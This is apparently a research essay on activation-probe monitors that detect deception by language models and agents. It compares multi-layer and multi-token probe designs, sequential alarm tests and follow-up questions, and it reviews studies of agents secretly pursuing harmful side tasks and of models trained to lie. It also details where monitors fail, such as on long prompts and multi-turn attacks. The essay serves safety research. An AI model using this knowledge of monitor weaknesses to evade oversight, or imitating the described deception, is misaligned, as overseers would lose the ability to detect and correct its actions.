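When a monitor reads six layers whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the AUROC rises only from 0.92 to 0.93, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 37% to 41%. With ρ = 0.5, the AUROC rises to 0.97 and detection to 62%. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their errors are probably highly correlated.

A second method is concatenation, which joins the vectors from several layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write the input for one token as

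ψ = [h(ℓ₁); h(ℓ₂); …].

A linear probe on ψ computes w₁·h(ℓ₁) + w₂·h(ℓ₂) + … + b. This is still a sum of one score per layer, but all the weights are now trained together, so one layer's weights can cancel something irrelevant that another layer also contains. Separately trained probes cannot learn to do this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters.

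The third method uses attention, so the probe can weight the layers differently for each input. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats the activations from successive layers like successive words in a sentence. The probe compresses each activation vector, then passes the sequence through a transformer of one or two layers. An extra learned vector at the start of the sequence collects the result, and a linear classifier turns it into a score.

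The toy model shows what the simpler methods can miss. Even with both the early vector, (t, 0), and the late vector, (0, a), a linear probe fails because lying depends on the product ta. Averaging fails as well, even if the probe at each layer is a large neural network. Let f(t) be any score computed from the early vector and g(a) any score computed from the late one. The totals are then:

| Case | t | a | Total score |
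|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | f(1) + g(1) |
| Honest | −1 | −1 | f(−1) + g(−1) |
| Lie | 1 | −1 | f(1) + g(−1) |
| Lie | −1 | 1 | f(−1) + g(1) |

The two honest scores have the same sum as the two lying scores, so the pairs have the same midpoint. If one pair is wider, its scores lie on either side of the other pair. If the pairs are equally wide, they are identical. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 either way.

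A bilinear reader, which multiplies a quantity from one layer by a quantity from another, solves the problem. With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the score

s = −(u·h(early))(v·h(late)) = −ta

is 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest answer. Attention across layers can do the same, because it can bring t and a into one vector, where the probe's feed-forward step can combine them. For real models, the difficulty is size. A bilinear score that allows every product between two vectors of 8,192 numbers has about 67 million weights, so practical designs compress the vectors first.

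The monitor needs to read two layers here only because it skipped the middle layer, (t, a), where a small nonlinear probe could have computed the product by itself. If any layer contains both parts in readable form, some probe on that layer alone can detect the lie.

### Gains from averaging and concatenation

The largest reported gains for deception come from averaging-style ensembles, which combine probes from several layers. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* tested 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters and found that single-layer probes failed entirely on some types of deception. Ensembles raised AUROC by 29% on a dataset about insider trading and by 78% on one called Harm-Pressure Knowledge.

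The 78% improvement is possible only if the single-layer probe's AUROC was 0.56 or lower, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. That is close to guessing, or worse than guessing if the probe scored lies as less deceptive than honest answers, as Moustafa and colleagues' probes did on false denials of knowledge. The gain may have occurred because the layers held complementary information, or because the single-layer probe read an unsuitable layer.

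Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared different numbers of layers more directly, though for harmful content rather than deception. They trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards, using a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chat. When the probe read activations from all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. More attacks consistently succeeded against probes that read fewer layers.

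*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found no advantage in reading all layers. It compared a probe at 80% of the model's depth with a probe of the same type on the concatenated activations of all layers. The researchers had fixed this depth in advance, so they could not have picked it for its test results. On a safety-classification task, the linear probes had similar AUROCs. With a small neural network of 64 hidden units as the probe, the single-layer version did better on both datasets. The all-layer version had many more weights to fit, which may explain why it did worse.

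These results don't necessarily conflict. The tasks differ, and Anthropic's comparison used a strict threshold, at which detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently.

### The FIBS experiments

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the most extensive test of probes that read several layers for deception. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a contextual falsehood. The team built 76% of the transcripts from existing datasets by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that was either true or false. Another 18% came from models playing deception games, following instructions to lie, or continuing a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved badly. The remaining 6% covered special cases, including assistants that misreport an earlier tool result.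 The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

Only 5.5% of the FIBS transcripts contain reasoning, and models other than the ones under test wrote nearly all the transcripts. FIBS therefore mostly shows a model's activations while it processes another model's lie.

All the probes read the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. In Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 60 layers, these are layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54. The parameter counts below are for that model.

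| Probe | How it combines the six layers | Tokens it reads | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages the outputs of six linear probes | The last one | 24,582 |
| MLPEnsemble | Averages the outputs of six small neural networks | The last one | 6,294,534 |
| EFC | Concatenates and compresses them, then computes means and covariances | The whole last question and reply | 3,178,881 |
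| Axial | Uses attention across tokens and across layers | The whole last question and reply | 7,347,969 |

EFC stands for early-fusion covariance. At each token, the probe joins the six vectors and compresses them to a vector g of 64 numbers. Over n tokens with mean ḡ, it then computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ.

Each entry off the diagonal is the average product of two features' deviations from their means, and the features can come from different layers. Suppose that one feature carries t from an early layer and another carries a from a late layer at half of the tokens, and that both are zero at the rest. Their covariance is

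ta/2 − (t/2)(a/2) = ta/4,

which is negative exactly when the model lies. EFC is therefore a bilinear reader, but one that depends on variation between tokens. If t and a had the same values at every token, the covariance would be zero and the probe would miss the lie.

The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. In each block, attention first combines information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then from the six layers at the same token. A feed-forward step follows each attention step. The probe can also compute products across layers, while the two ensembles can only add separate layer scores.

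### Catching agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that use tools. Every agent had an ordinary task, and in some episodes the system prompt also gave it a harmful side task to carry out secretly, such as an unauthorised bank transfer. In SHADE-Arena, nine models each attempted 14 scenarios 50 times. In BashArena, the largest model from each of three families worked on 628 system-administration and programming tasks, once honestly and once with each of four side tasks.

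The team used Claude Haiku 5.5 to identify which steps served the side task. They counted the first such step and all later ones as positive cases, and earlier steps and honest episodes as negative cases. Before the probes scored each step, the team added a question about whether the agent had done anything it should not have.

For comparison, language models read the transcript and gave each step a suspicion score. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest of these text monitors. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate on the same BashArena steps from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, EFC caught 73% of the positive steps and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%. When the agent was Kimi K3, EFC caught 92%, and Kimi K3 monitoring its own transcripts caught 76%. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena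 episodes, however, GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more as a text monitor (65.1%) than EFC did (64.5%).

The text monitors had no access to the system prompt that assigned the side task, while the probes read activations that could carry traces of it. Recognising that prompt would not have been enough to separate positive from negative steps, because the steps before the side task began had the same prompt and counted as negative. These earlier steps made up 35% of the negative steps for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on SHADE-Arena. The prompt still gave the probes a clue that no monitor would have if an agent developed a harmful plan by itself.

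Refusals also affected some comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the 21,720 steps in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's SHADE-Arena episodes. The team gave each refusal the highest possible suspicion score. About 5% of the negative steps triggered a refusal, so no threshold could bring this monitor's false-positive rate down to 1%.

### How the four designs compare

On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98, MLPEnsemble 0.94, and LinearEnsemble 0.89.

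At a 1% false-positive rate, the designs also differed on other models. The table gives the share of positive SHADE-Arena steps that each probe caught.

| Agent | LinearEnsemble | MLPEnsemble | Axial | EFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 29.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 9.0% | 3.2% |

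On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest probe caught the most, and the two designs that can compute products across layers caught the least. On Kimi K3, the order was reversed. The pattern differed again on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, where EFC caught 73.0%, the axial probe 50.3% and MLPEnsemble 21.8%. If lies were generally spread across layers so that only joint reading could detect them, the axial and EFC probes should have had a more consistent advantage.

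We cannot tell from this experiment what caused the differences, because the main comparison changes the treatment of layers, the number of tokens and the capacity of the probe at the same time. LinearEnsemble and MLPEnsemble also read all six layers, so the comparison does not test one layer against several. EFC's advantage on Kimi K3 could come from products across layers, from the additional tokens, or from having 129 times as many parameters as LinearEnsemble.

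Training may account for part of the gap too. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and used them for every model. On Kimi K3, other settings would have raised MLPEnsemble's average AUROC on held-out FIBS data from 0.917 to 0.946. MLPEnsemble also needed the most data. Training on the full set instead of 39,000 transcripts raised its SHADE-Arena AUROC on Kimi K3 by 0.175, compared with 0.002 for EFC. The linear probes were probably undertrained as well, because their loss was still falling steeply at the highest learning rate the team tried.

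Kimi K3's prompt format keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which might have helped the probes that read more tokens. This explanation seems less likely because the axial and EFC probes did not outperform the ensembles when the team kept the reasoning for Nemotron-3 models.

The only results for single layers come from a different test, in which models deny hidden goals. Linear probes at each of the four deeper layers had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, while the axial probe had 0.94. The axial probe again read more tokens and had far more parameters. In a related test, which added a question about truthfulness and used a different set of honest answers, LinearEnsemble nearly matched the axial probe, with a median of 0.90 compared with 0.91. The two tests are too different to determine how much of the ensemble's improvement over single-layer probes came from averaging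 layers.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would vary only the layers. Both versions of the probe would read the same tokens, train on the same examples and have about the same number of parameters. The single-layer version of EFC would need a wider compressed vector, since it starts with a sixth of the inputs. The single-layer axial probe could read six copies of the same layer, which would keep the architecture and parameter count identical. If the version with six different layers still did better, its advantage would have to come from what those layers contain.

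Comparisons between single-layer and multi-layer monitors must also use the same training prompts. Natarajan and colleagues analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt in the training data explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, substantially more than the choice of layer, the rest of the training data or the method of combining tokens. A small difference in prompts could therefore outweigh any benefit from extra layers.

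The single layer has to be chosen on data not used in the final test. Otherwise, the researcher picks the highest of several noisy scores, and that score is too high on average. If 12 layers are equally good and each AUROC estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 0.03, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.05 on average. Errors at different layers are correlated in practice, so the actual bias is smaller.

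Acharya and colleagues measured this bias in their study of spelling. They divided the examples into three parts, chose the layer for each part using the other two, and compared the result with taking the best of 12 layers. Taking the best layer overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Each task had 800 examples, and the bias could be larger for deception datasets with only a few dozen lies. The largest overstatement, 0.019, exceeds the best probe's 0.010 lead over the strongest text monitor on SHADE-Arena.

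Choosing the layer on the test data favours the single-layer probe, while choosing a poor layer puts it at a disadvantage. In von Klinski and colleagues' replication, the choice between layer 4 and layer 22 depended on which held-out data they used. The held-out data must therefore resemble the lies the monitor is meant to catch, and operators may not have any examples of those. Averaging over layers avoids the choice, so it could be safer even when one layer contains all the information.

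## When must a monitor follow the computation across tokens?

A layer slice contains the vectors of all tokens so far, but a single-vector reading takes only one of them, usually the last. That can fail for three reasons:

- The evidence appears at a token nobody can predict, such as the word with which an agent first misstates a result.
- The evidence is weak at every token, so no single score means much.
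- An earlier event decides whether the statement is a lie, and the current vector does not expose that event. An agent might report a successful file transfer long after the tool returned an error.

A monitor can handle the first two by scoring every token and pooling the scores, but a pooling rule that works well for one can work poorly for the other.

### Weak evidence at every token

Suppose a probe's score at each token is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in honest responses and 0.5 in deceptive ones. One score gives an AUROC of Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64. Over n independent tokens, deception raises the mean of the summed score by 0.5n, while the standard deviation of the sum is √n, so the two means are 0.5√n standard deviations apart. With 16 tokens, they are 2 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.92. Under these assumptions the sum is a sufficient statistic,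 so no other way of combining the scores does better.

As with layers, though, errors at different tokens are usually correlated. With correlation ρ between every pair of scores, the separation is only

0.5 · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between tokens | AUROC with 16 tokens | AUROC with unlimited tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The topic of a conversation could raise or lower every token's score by a similar amount, which would keep the scores correlated however far apart the tokens are. Reading more tokens cannot remove this error. Other correlations fade with distance, so a longer response helps, but less than it would if the scores were independent. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured a detector whose scores stayed correlated for so long that about 22 tokens gave as much information as one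 independent reading. At that rate, 16 independent readings take about 350 tokens. The detector was a recurrent network, which smooths its scores over time by design, so a plain probe's scores may be less correlated.

A monitor that ignores correlation between tokens will also overstate its confidence. *SLAM* (2026), a method for recognising watermarked text, averages projections of the residual stream and assumes that the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. It then calibrates the result on unwatermarked text, which can correct for errors in that assumption.

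### Strong evidence at one unknown token

Now suppose that a deceptive response has 100 tokens with independent noise of variance 1, and that deception raises the score of just one token, by 4. Averaging raises the mean by 0.04, against a standard deviation of 0.1. The separation is 0.4 and the AUROC only 0.61. Taking the highest score instead gives

AUROC = 1 − 100 ∫ Φ(x)¹⁹⁸ Φ(x − 4) φ(x) dx ≈ 0.94,

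where φ is the normal density. At a 1% false-positive rate, the maximum catches about 61% of deceptive responses and the average less than 3%.

The maximum does worse when the evidence is weak everywhere, because it discards all scores but one:

| Effect of deception | AUROC of the average | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all 16 tokens by 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Raises one of 100 tokens by 4 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

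In the second case, both rules do worse on longer responses. With 10,000 tokens, the average has an AUROC of 0.51. The maximum catches only 23% at a 1% false-positive rate, because longer honest text has many more chances to produce a high score. An operator who keeps the threshold from the 100-token responses would flag about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of honest 10,000-token responses.

### Raising the alarm while the model is writing

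Pooling over a finished response comes too late if the monitor is supposed to stop an action. A sequential test updates its evidence after every token and decides as soon as it has enough. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up the log-likelihood ratios

Sₙ = Σ log(p₁(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ)).

The test classifies the response as deceptive when S reaches an upper limit of about log((1 − β)/α), and as honest when S reaches a lower limit of about log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the chosen false-positive rate, and β is the share of deceptive responses the test misses. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses this test to estimate how many tokens it takes to tell a better language model from a worse one.

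In the weak-evidence example, each token contributes 0.5x − 0.125. For α = 1% and β = 5%, the test needs on average about 33 independent tokens to recognise a deceptive response and 23 to clear an honest one. A fixed-length test needs 63 for the same error rates.

Wald's test assumes that a response is deceptive throughout or not at all. A model can also start honestly and begin to deceive partway through, and a long honest opening would then count against detection. The cumulative sum test, CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

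Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ))).

It raises an alarm when S crosses a threshold. If the operator accepts one false alarm per γ honest tokens on average, the delay after deception begins is roughly

ln γ / D,

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per deceptive token. Itkin cites the theorem that no test can do better when γ is large. D is 0.125 in the example, so the delay is about 37 tokens for γ = 100 and 74 for γ = 10,000. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay.

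Real detectors are much further from this limit. Itkin tested several on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a set of model outputs in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. The detectors read 33 features of the text and its token probabilities, not activations. With one false alarm allowed per 100 faithful tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
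|---|---|---|
| Linear, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from scoring each token better, and less than a quarter came from accumulating the scores. Accumulation is therefore a poor substitute for a good probe. The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens was also generous, because responses averaged about 120 tokens, so it allowed roughly one false alarm per honest response.

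A monitor that repeatedly applies an ordinary test as data arrive has a similar problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to detect changes in a system that evaluates language models. On two datasets, repeated standard tests raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams with no change, compared with 3% for a test designed to remain valid whenever the operator checks the results. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends sequential alarms for whole streams of conversations too, where an update might change how often the model refuses or hallucinates.

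### Pooling with windows and attention

Between the average and the maximum, a monitor can average the scores within a short moving window and keep the highest average. This suits evidence that lasts for a sentence or so. Another option is attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight each token deserves. For one attention head with learned vectors q and v, the pooled score is

A = Σ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ).

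If q is zero, all weights are equal and A is the average score. If q is a large multiple of v, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token and A is close to the maximum score. Training can find a q between these extremes, or one that weights tokens by a different property from the one v scores.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules in probes for detecting conversations where the model's output could have serious consequences. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Attention, the average and an average weighted by the probe's own scores did best, with small differences between them. Reading only the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the windowed average did nearly as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, where the team suspects that specific words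 revealed the stakes.

Reading only the last token sometimes works better than averaging across tokens. In a 2025 post on attention probes, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported tests on two small Gemma models. Averaging usually beat the last token on one collection of text-classification datasets but usually did worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly outperformed averaging, while those with one head had mixed results on the first collection.

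On the second collection, attention probes with eight heads were not clearly better than probes on the last token, even though an attention probe with position weights can learn to read only that token. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever simple rule suits the dataset. Their main benefit may be that nobody has to know in advance which rule that is.

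### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports the largest published test of pooling over long texts. The team trained probes on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All but the linear probes first passed each token's vector through a small neural network. The training prompts were mostly short and included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The long test prompts surrounded a request with code from public repositories, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

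The team compared attention and averaging with two designs of its own. MultiMax replaces each attention head's weighted average with a maximum, then sums the results across heads. The windowed attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and keeps the highest average. The last row gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text.

| Monitor | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Benign multi-turn conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
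|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 99% | 8% | 63% |
| Attention | 0% | 88% | 3% | 36% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 5% | 29% |
| Windowed attention | 1.2% | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3% | 31% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 82% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6% | 20% | 14% |

The linear probe missed only 14% of short attacks, so length caused most of its failures on long ones. But its training may have made it weaker than necessary. On public datasets, the team's linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for earlier researchers' logistic regression.

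Ordinary attention fails for a related reason, which is that a harmful token gets less weight as the text gets longer. If q·h is 8 higher at one harmful token than at all the others, that token gets 97% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000. Training on long prompts solved this but took 22 times as much compute. The windowed probe did nearly as well without that training, because none of its windows contains more than ten tokens.

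The 82% false-alarm rate shows the opposite problem. The team set every threshold on short prompts, and a maximum over 900,000 tokens is far more likely to cross such a threshold. When the team gave missed attacks less weight in choosing thresholds, the same probe flagged 23% of benign long prompts and still missed only 0.9% of long attacks, but it missed 18% of short attacks instead of 10%. A threshold that depends on length might avoid some of that trade-off.

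Multi-turn attacks, which begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, remained difficult for every probe with a tolerable false-alarm rate. The differences between probes are also uncertain. The reported false-alarm rates for benign multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the gap between 3% and 11% is probably five conversations.

Google has put misuse probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products. The experiments covered only users' prompts, so they do not show how well the same designs would detect deception that starts partway through a model's answer.

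An attention probe can also run during generation without storing old activations. For each head, the software keeps the current pooled score A and the sum Z of all exponential weights so far. When a new token arrives with weight e^s and score v, it adds e^s to Z and then updates

A ← A + (e^s/Z)(v − A).

The cost per token stays constant however long the text gets.

### When an earlier event decides the label

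Suppose the tool result leaves the vector (t, 0) at one token, the agent's later report leaves (0, a) at another, and all other tokens have (0, 0). The report is a lie when t and a differ. Averaging any linear score over the tokens gives an AUROC of 0.5, for the same reason that averaging scores from two layers did.

MultiMax can solve this small case. One head keeps the highest value of the sum of the two coordinates, and the other keeps the highest value of the negative of that sum. Their total is 1 if t and a agree and 2 if they differ. But suppose the agent transfers two files, one successfully and one not, and reports both results correctly. Both signs then appear in the text, so the total is 2 and the probe flags an honest agent. To avoid this, a monitor has to match each report to its result.

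*NeuroFilter* (2026) handles multi-turn attacks by tracking how the activation at a fixed position changes from one turn to the next. This can reveal a conversation drifting towards a violation even when each prompt looks harmless by itself, but it does not match a particular report with a particular result.

Attention already gives the monitored model a way to do such matching. While the model writes the report, attention can find the relevant tool result and combine it with the report, and a probe may then be able to read the lie from a single vector. But the model need not represent the comparison at that token if the comparison doesn't help it write the next word.

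### Asking a follow-up question

A monitor may need to follow the computation across tokens when it asks the model what it has done. After each step of an agent's work, Hollinsworth and colleagues copied the conversation and added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They also supplied the answer, "No.", instead of letting the model generate it. At every layer, the tokens of the question and answer attend to the earlier conversation, so their vectors can contain evidence of an unauthorised action. A probe reads those vectors, and the agent continues without the question in its context.

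Hollinsworth and colleagues then repeated the reading with "Yes." as the answer and subtracted one score from the other. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out. Each answer needs only a short extra computation because the software can reuse the conversation's keys and values.

The question is the same for every conversation, so it adds no information about what the agent did, but it makes existing information easier to use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a related reason for probing the last position of a prompt, the only one that can draw on the entire prompt. The question also influences what attention retrieves at that position. Because the question's tokens attend at every layer, they can collect evidence from lower layers that is harder to read at higher ones.

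In this setup, the four FIBS probes read only tokens of the question and answer, not the agent's actions. Anything they detected about the agent's earlier work had reached those tokens through the model's attention. A weaker model should therefore give a less reliable reading. In SHADE-Arena, changing the wording of the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. Size is not the only factor, because wording still changed AUROC by up to 0.12 on Nemotron-3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters.

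The team compared three questions:

- "Did you take any actions misaligned to the user's intent?"
- "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
- "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?"

The question about a hidden side task gave the highest AUROC in 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe in SHADE-Arena and 11 of 12 in BashArena. In BashArena's long episodes, the less specific questions produced false positives. Asking about a side task, rather than about anything the user did not request, raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on two of the three agents, and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3 with the linear ensemble. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because the question describes exactly how the researchers set up the misbehaviour. An operator who does not know what an agent might do would have to ask a more general question or several specific ones.

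A follow-up question does not guarantee a good probe either. In a post about Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, EleutherAI reported AUROCs for two of the organisers' baseline probes on two datasets, Iris and Notus:

| Model and dataset | Average over tokens | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, Iris | 0.475 | 0.479 |
| Qwen, Iris | 0.950 | 0.989 |
| Gemma, Iris | 0.812 | 0.753 |
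| Nemotron, Notus | 0.548 | 0.507 |
| Qwen, Notus | 0.617 | 0.480 |
| Gemma, Notus | 0.464 | 0.583 |

The follow-up probe was better in three cases and worse in three, and close to chance in most of them. EleutherAI concluded from the competition that a language model reading the transcript can use the context of a whole run in a way that probes cannot. The FIBS results contradict this as a general rule, since probes that read only a question and answer detected actions from earlier in long runs. Differences in training data could explain the discrepancy. Asking a question can make the evidence available at one token, but the probe must still have learned to recognize evidence of a lie there.

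## Does a probe measure deception or something that goes with it?

A probe learns what to recognise from its training labels, and the same labels can fit more than one description. If the model in the training examples lies exactly when it is instructed to, "lie" and "instructed to lie" give every example the same label. A probe that detects the instruction then does as well in training as one that detects the lie. The difference matters only later, when a model lies without being instructed to or ignores an instruction to lie.

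### One fit, two meanings

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. For a probe, the quantity in question is the property it measures. Suppose that the training activations are x₁, …, xₙ and that two candidate properties give them the labels yᵢ and zᵢ. Training picks the probe f that minimises

Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + penalty(f).

If yᵢ = zᵢ for every example, this expression is the same for both sets of labels, so training on either set produces the same probe. Even if there is only one best probe, the data don't determine which of the two properties it measures.

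In the toy model, the vector at the middle layer is (t, a), where t is the truth and a is the answer. Now let the answer have a different scale from the truth, so that the vector is (t, ca) for some positive number c. A researcher wants a probe for t and trains it only on honest answers, where a = t. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then gives weights proportional to (1, c). When the model lies, a = −t, and the score is proportional to

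(1, c)·(t, −ct) = (1 − c²)t.

When the model lies, the probe still identifies the truth correctly if c is less than 1, but if c is greater than 1 it tracks the answer instead and gets the truth wrong every time. In both cases it is perfect on honest answers, so testing on honest answers alone cannot reveal the problem.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described this ambiguity for AI systems that report what they know. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people, which could include a plan that tampers with the camera. The AI must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly, so the researchers add a second output, the reporter, and train it to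 answer questions about what is happening in the vault.

People can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would get all of these scenes right and so have the same training loss. A direct translator converts the predictor's own information into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Only the direct translator would report a theft that the video does not show. If the people labelling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

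Developers could try to get the direct translator either by adding training cases on which the reporters disagree or by making training favour it without such cases. Christiano and colleagues consider several versions of each approach and argue that all of them can fail. However, they wanted a method that works in the worst case, and a method that doesn't might still work on many real models.

### The ally and the rival

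In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that can separate the candidate labels. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It must answer with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. In the example below, K means 1 and L means 0.

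| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The answer the model gives, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Truth and action always agree on ally trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and always differ on rival trials. Because the letters change, the token label stays separate from both truth and action.

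Jayabahu trained logistic probes on the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The "ally-fit" probes used only ally trials for training, while the "mixed-fit" probes used both ally and rival trials. Jayabahu then tested both types of probe on held-out rival trials.

An ally-fit truth probe and an ally-fit action probe are the same probe, since their labels are the same. Its AUROC for truth on rival trials is the chance that a random trial with truth 1 scores higher than a random trial with truth 0. Because action is 1 − truth on these trials, its AUROC for action is the chance of the reverse order. If ties count as half, then

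AUROC(truth) + AUROC(action) = 1.

An ally-fit probe with an AUROC near 0 for truth therefore detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly. The score alone is not evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to lie for reward. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and lost points for doing the opposite. After training, it lied to the rival on every test trial. At the last layer, the ally-fit truth probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, while the mixed-fit probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations.

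| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fit AUROC for truth | Mixed-fit AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
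| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models were also trained for reward but did not learn to lie on demand. They gave every rival the same answer regardless of the secret, and that answer was false about half the time. Their ally-fit probes still read the truth fairly well. The same labelling rule therefore produced something close to a truth probe in some models and an answer probe in others.

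The outcome also depended on the layer. In Gemma, the ally-fit probe worked up to layer 16, but in one training run its AUROC fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.008 by layer 27. The toy model would produce this result if c grew past 1 with depth, although Jayabahu did not test that explanation. Mallen and colleagues had seen a milder version in their "quirky" models, where probes trained on truthful answers sometimes followed the model's output in later layers.

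The mixed-fit probe cannot get its result by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because truth is the exclusive or of those two and no weighted sum of them computes it. The last layer must therefore make the secret bit linearly readable in some other way.

### What the mixed-fit result leaves open

The ally-fit probe was trained on about 350 trials and the mixed-fit probe on about 700. Adding more ally trials would never make truth and action differ, but it could still change the direction the probe learns. Without a comparison at equal size, we can't say how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

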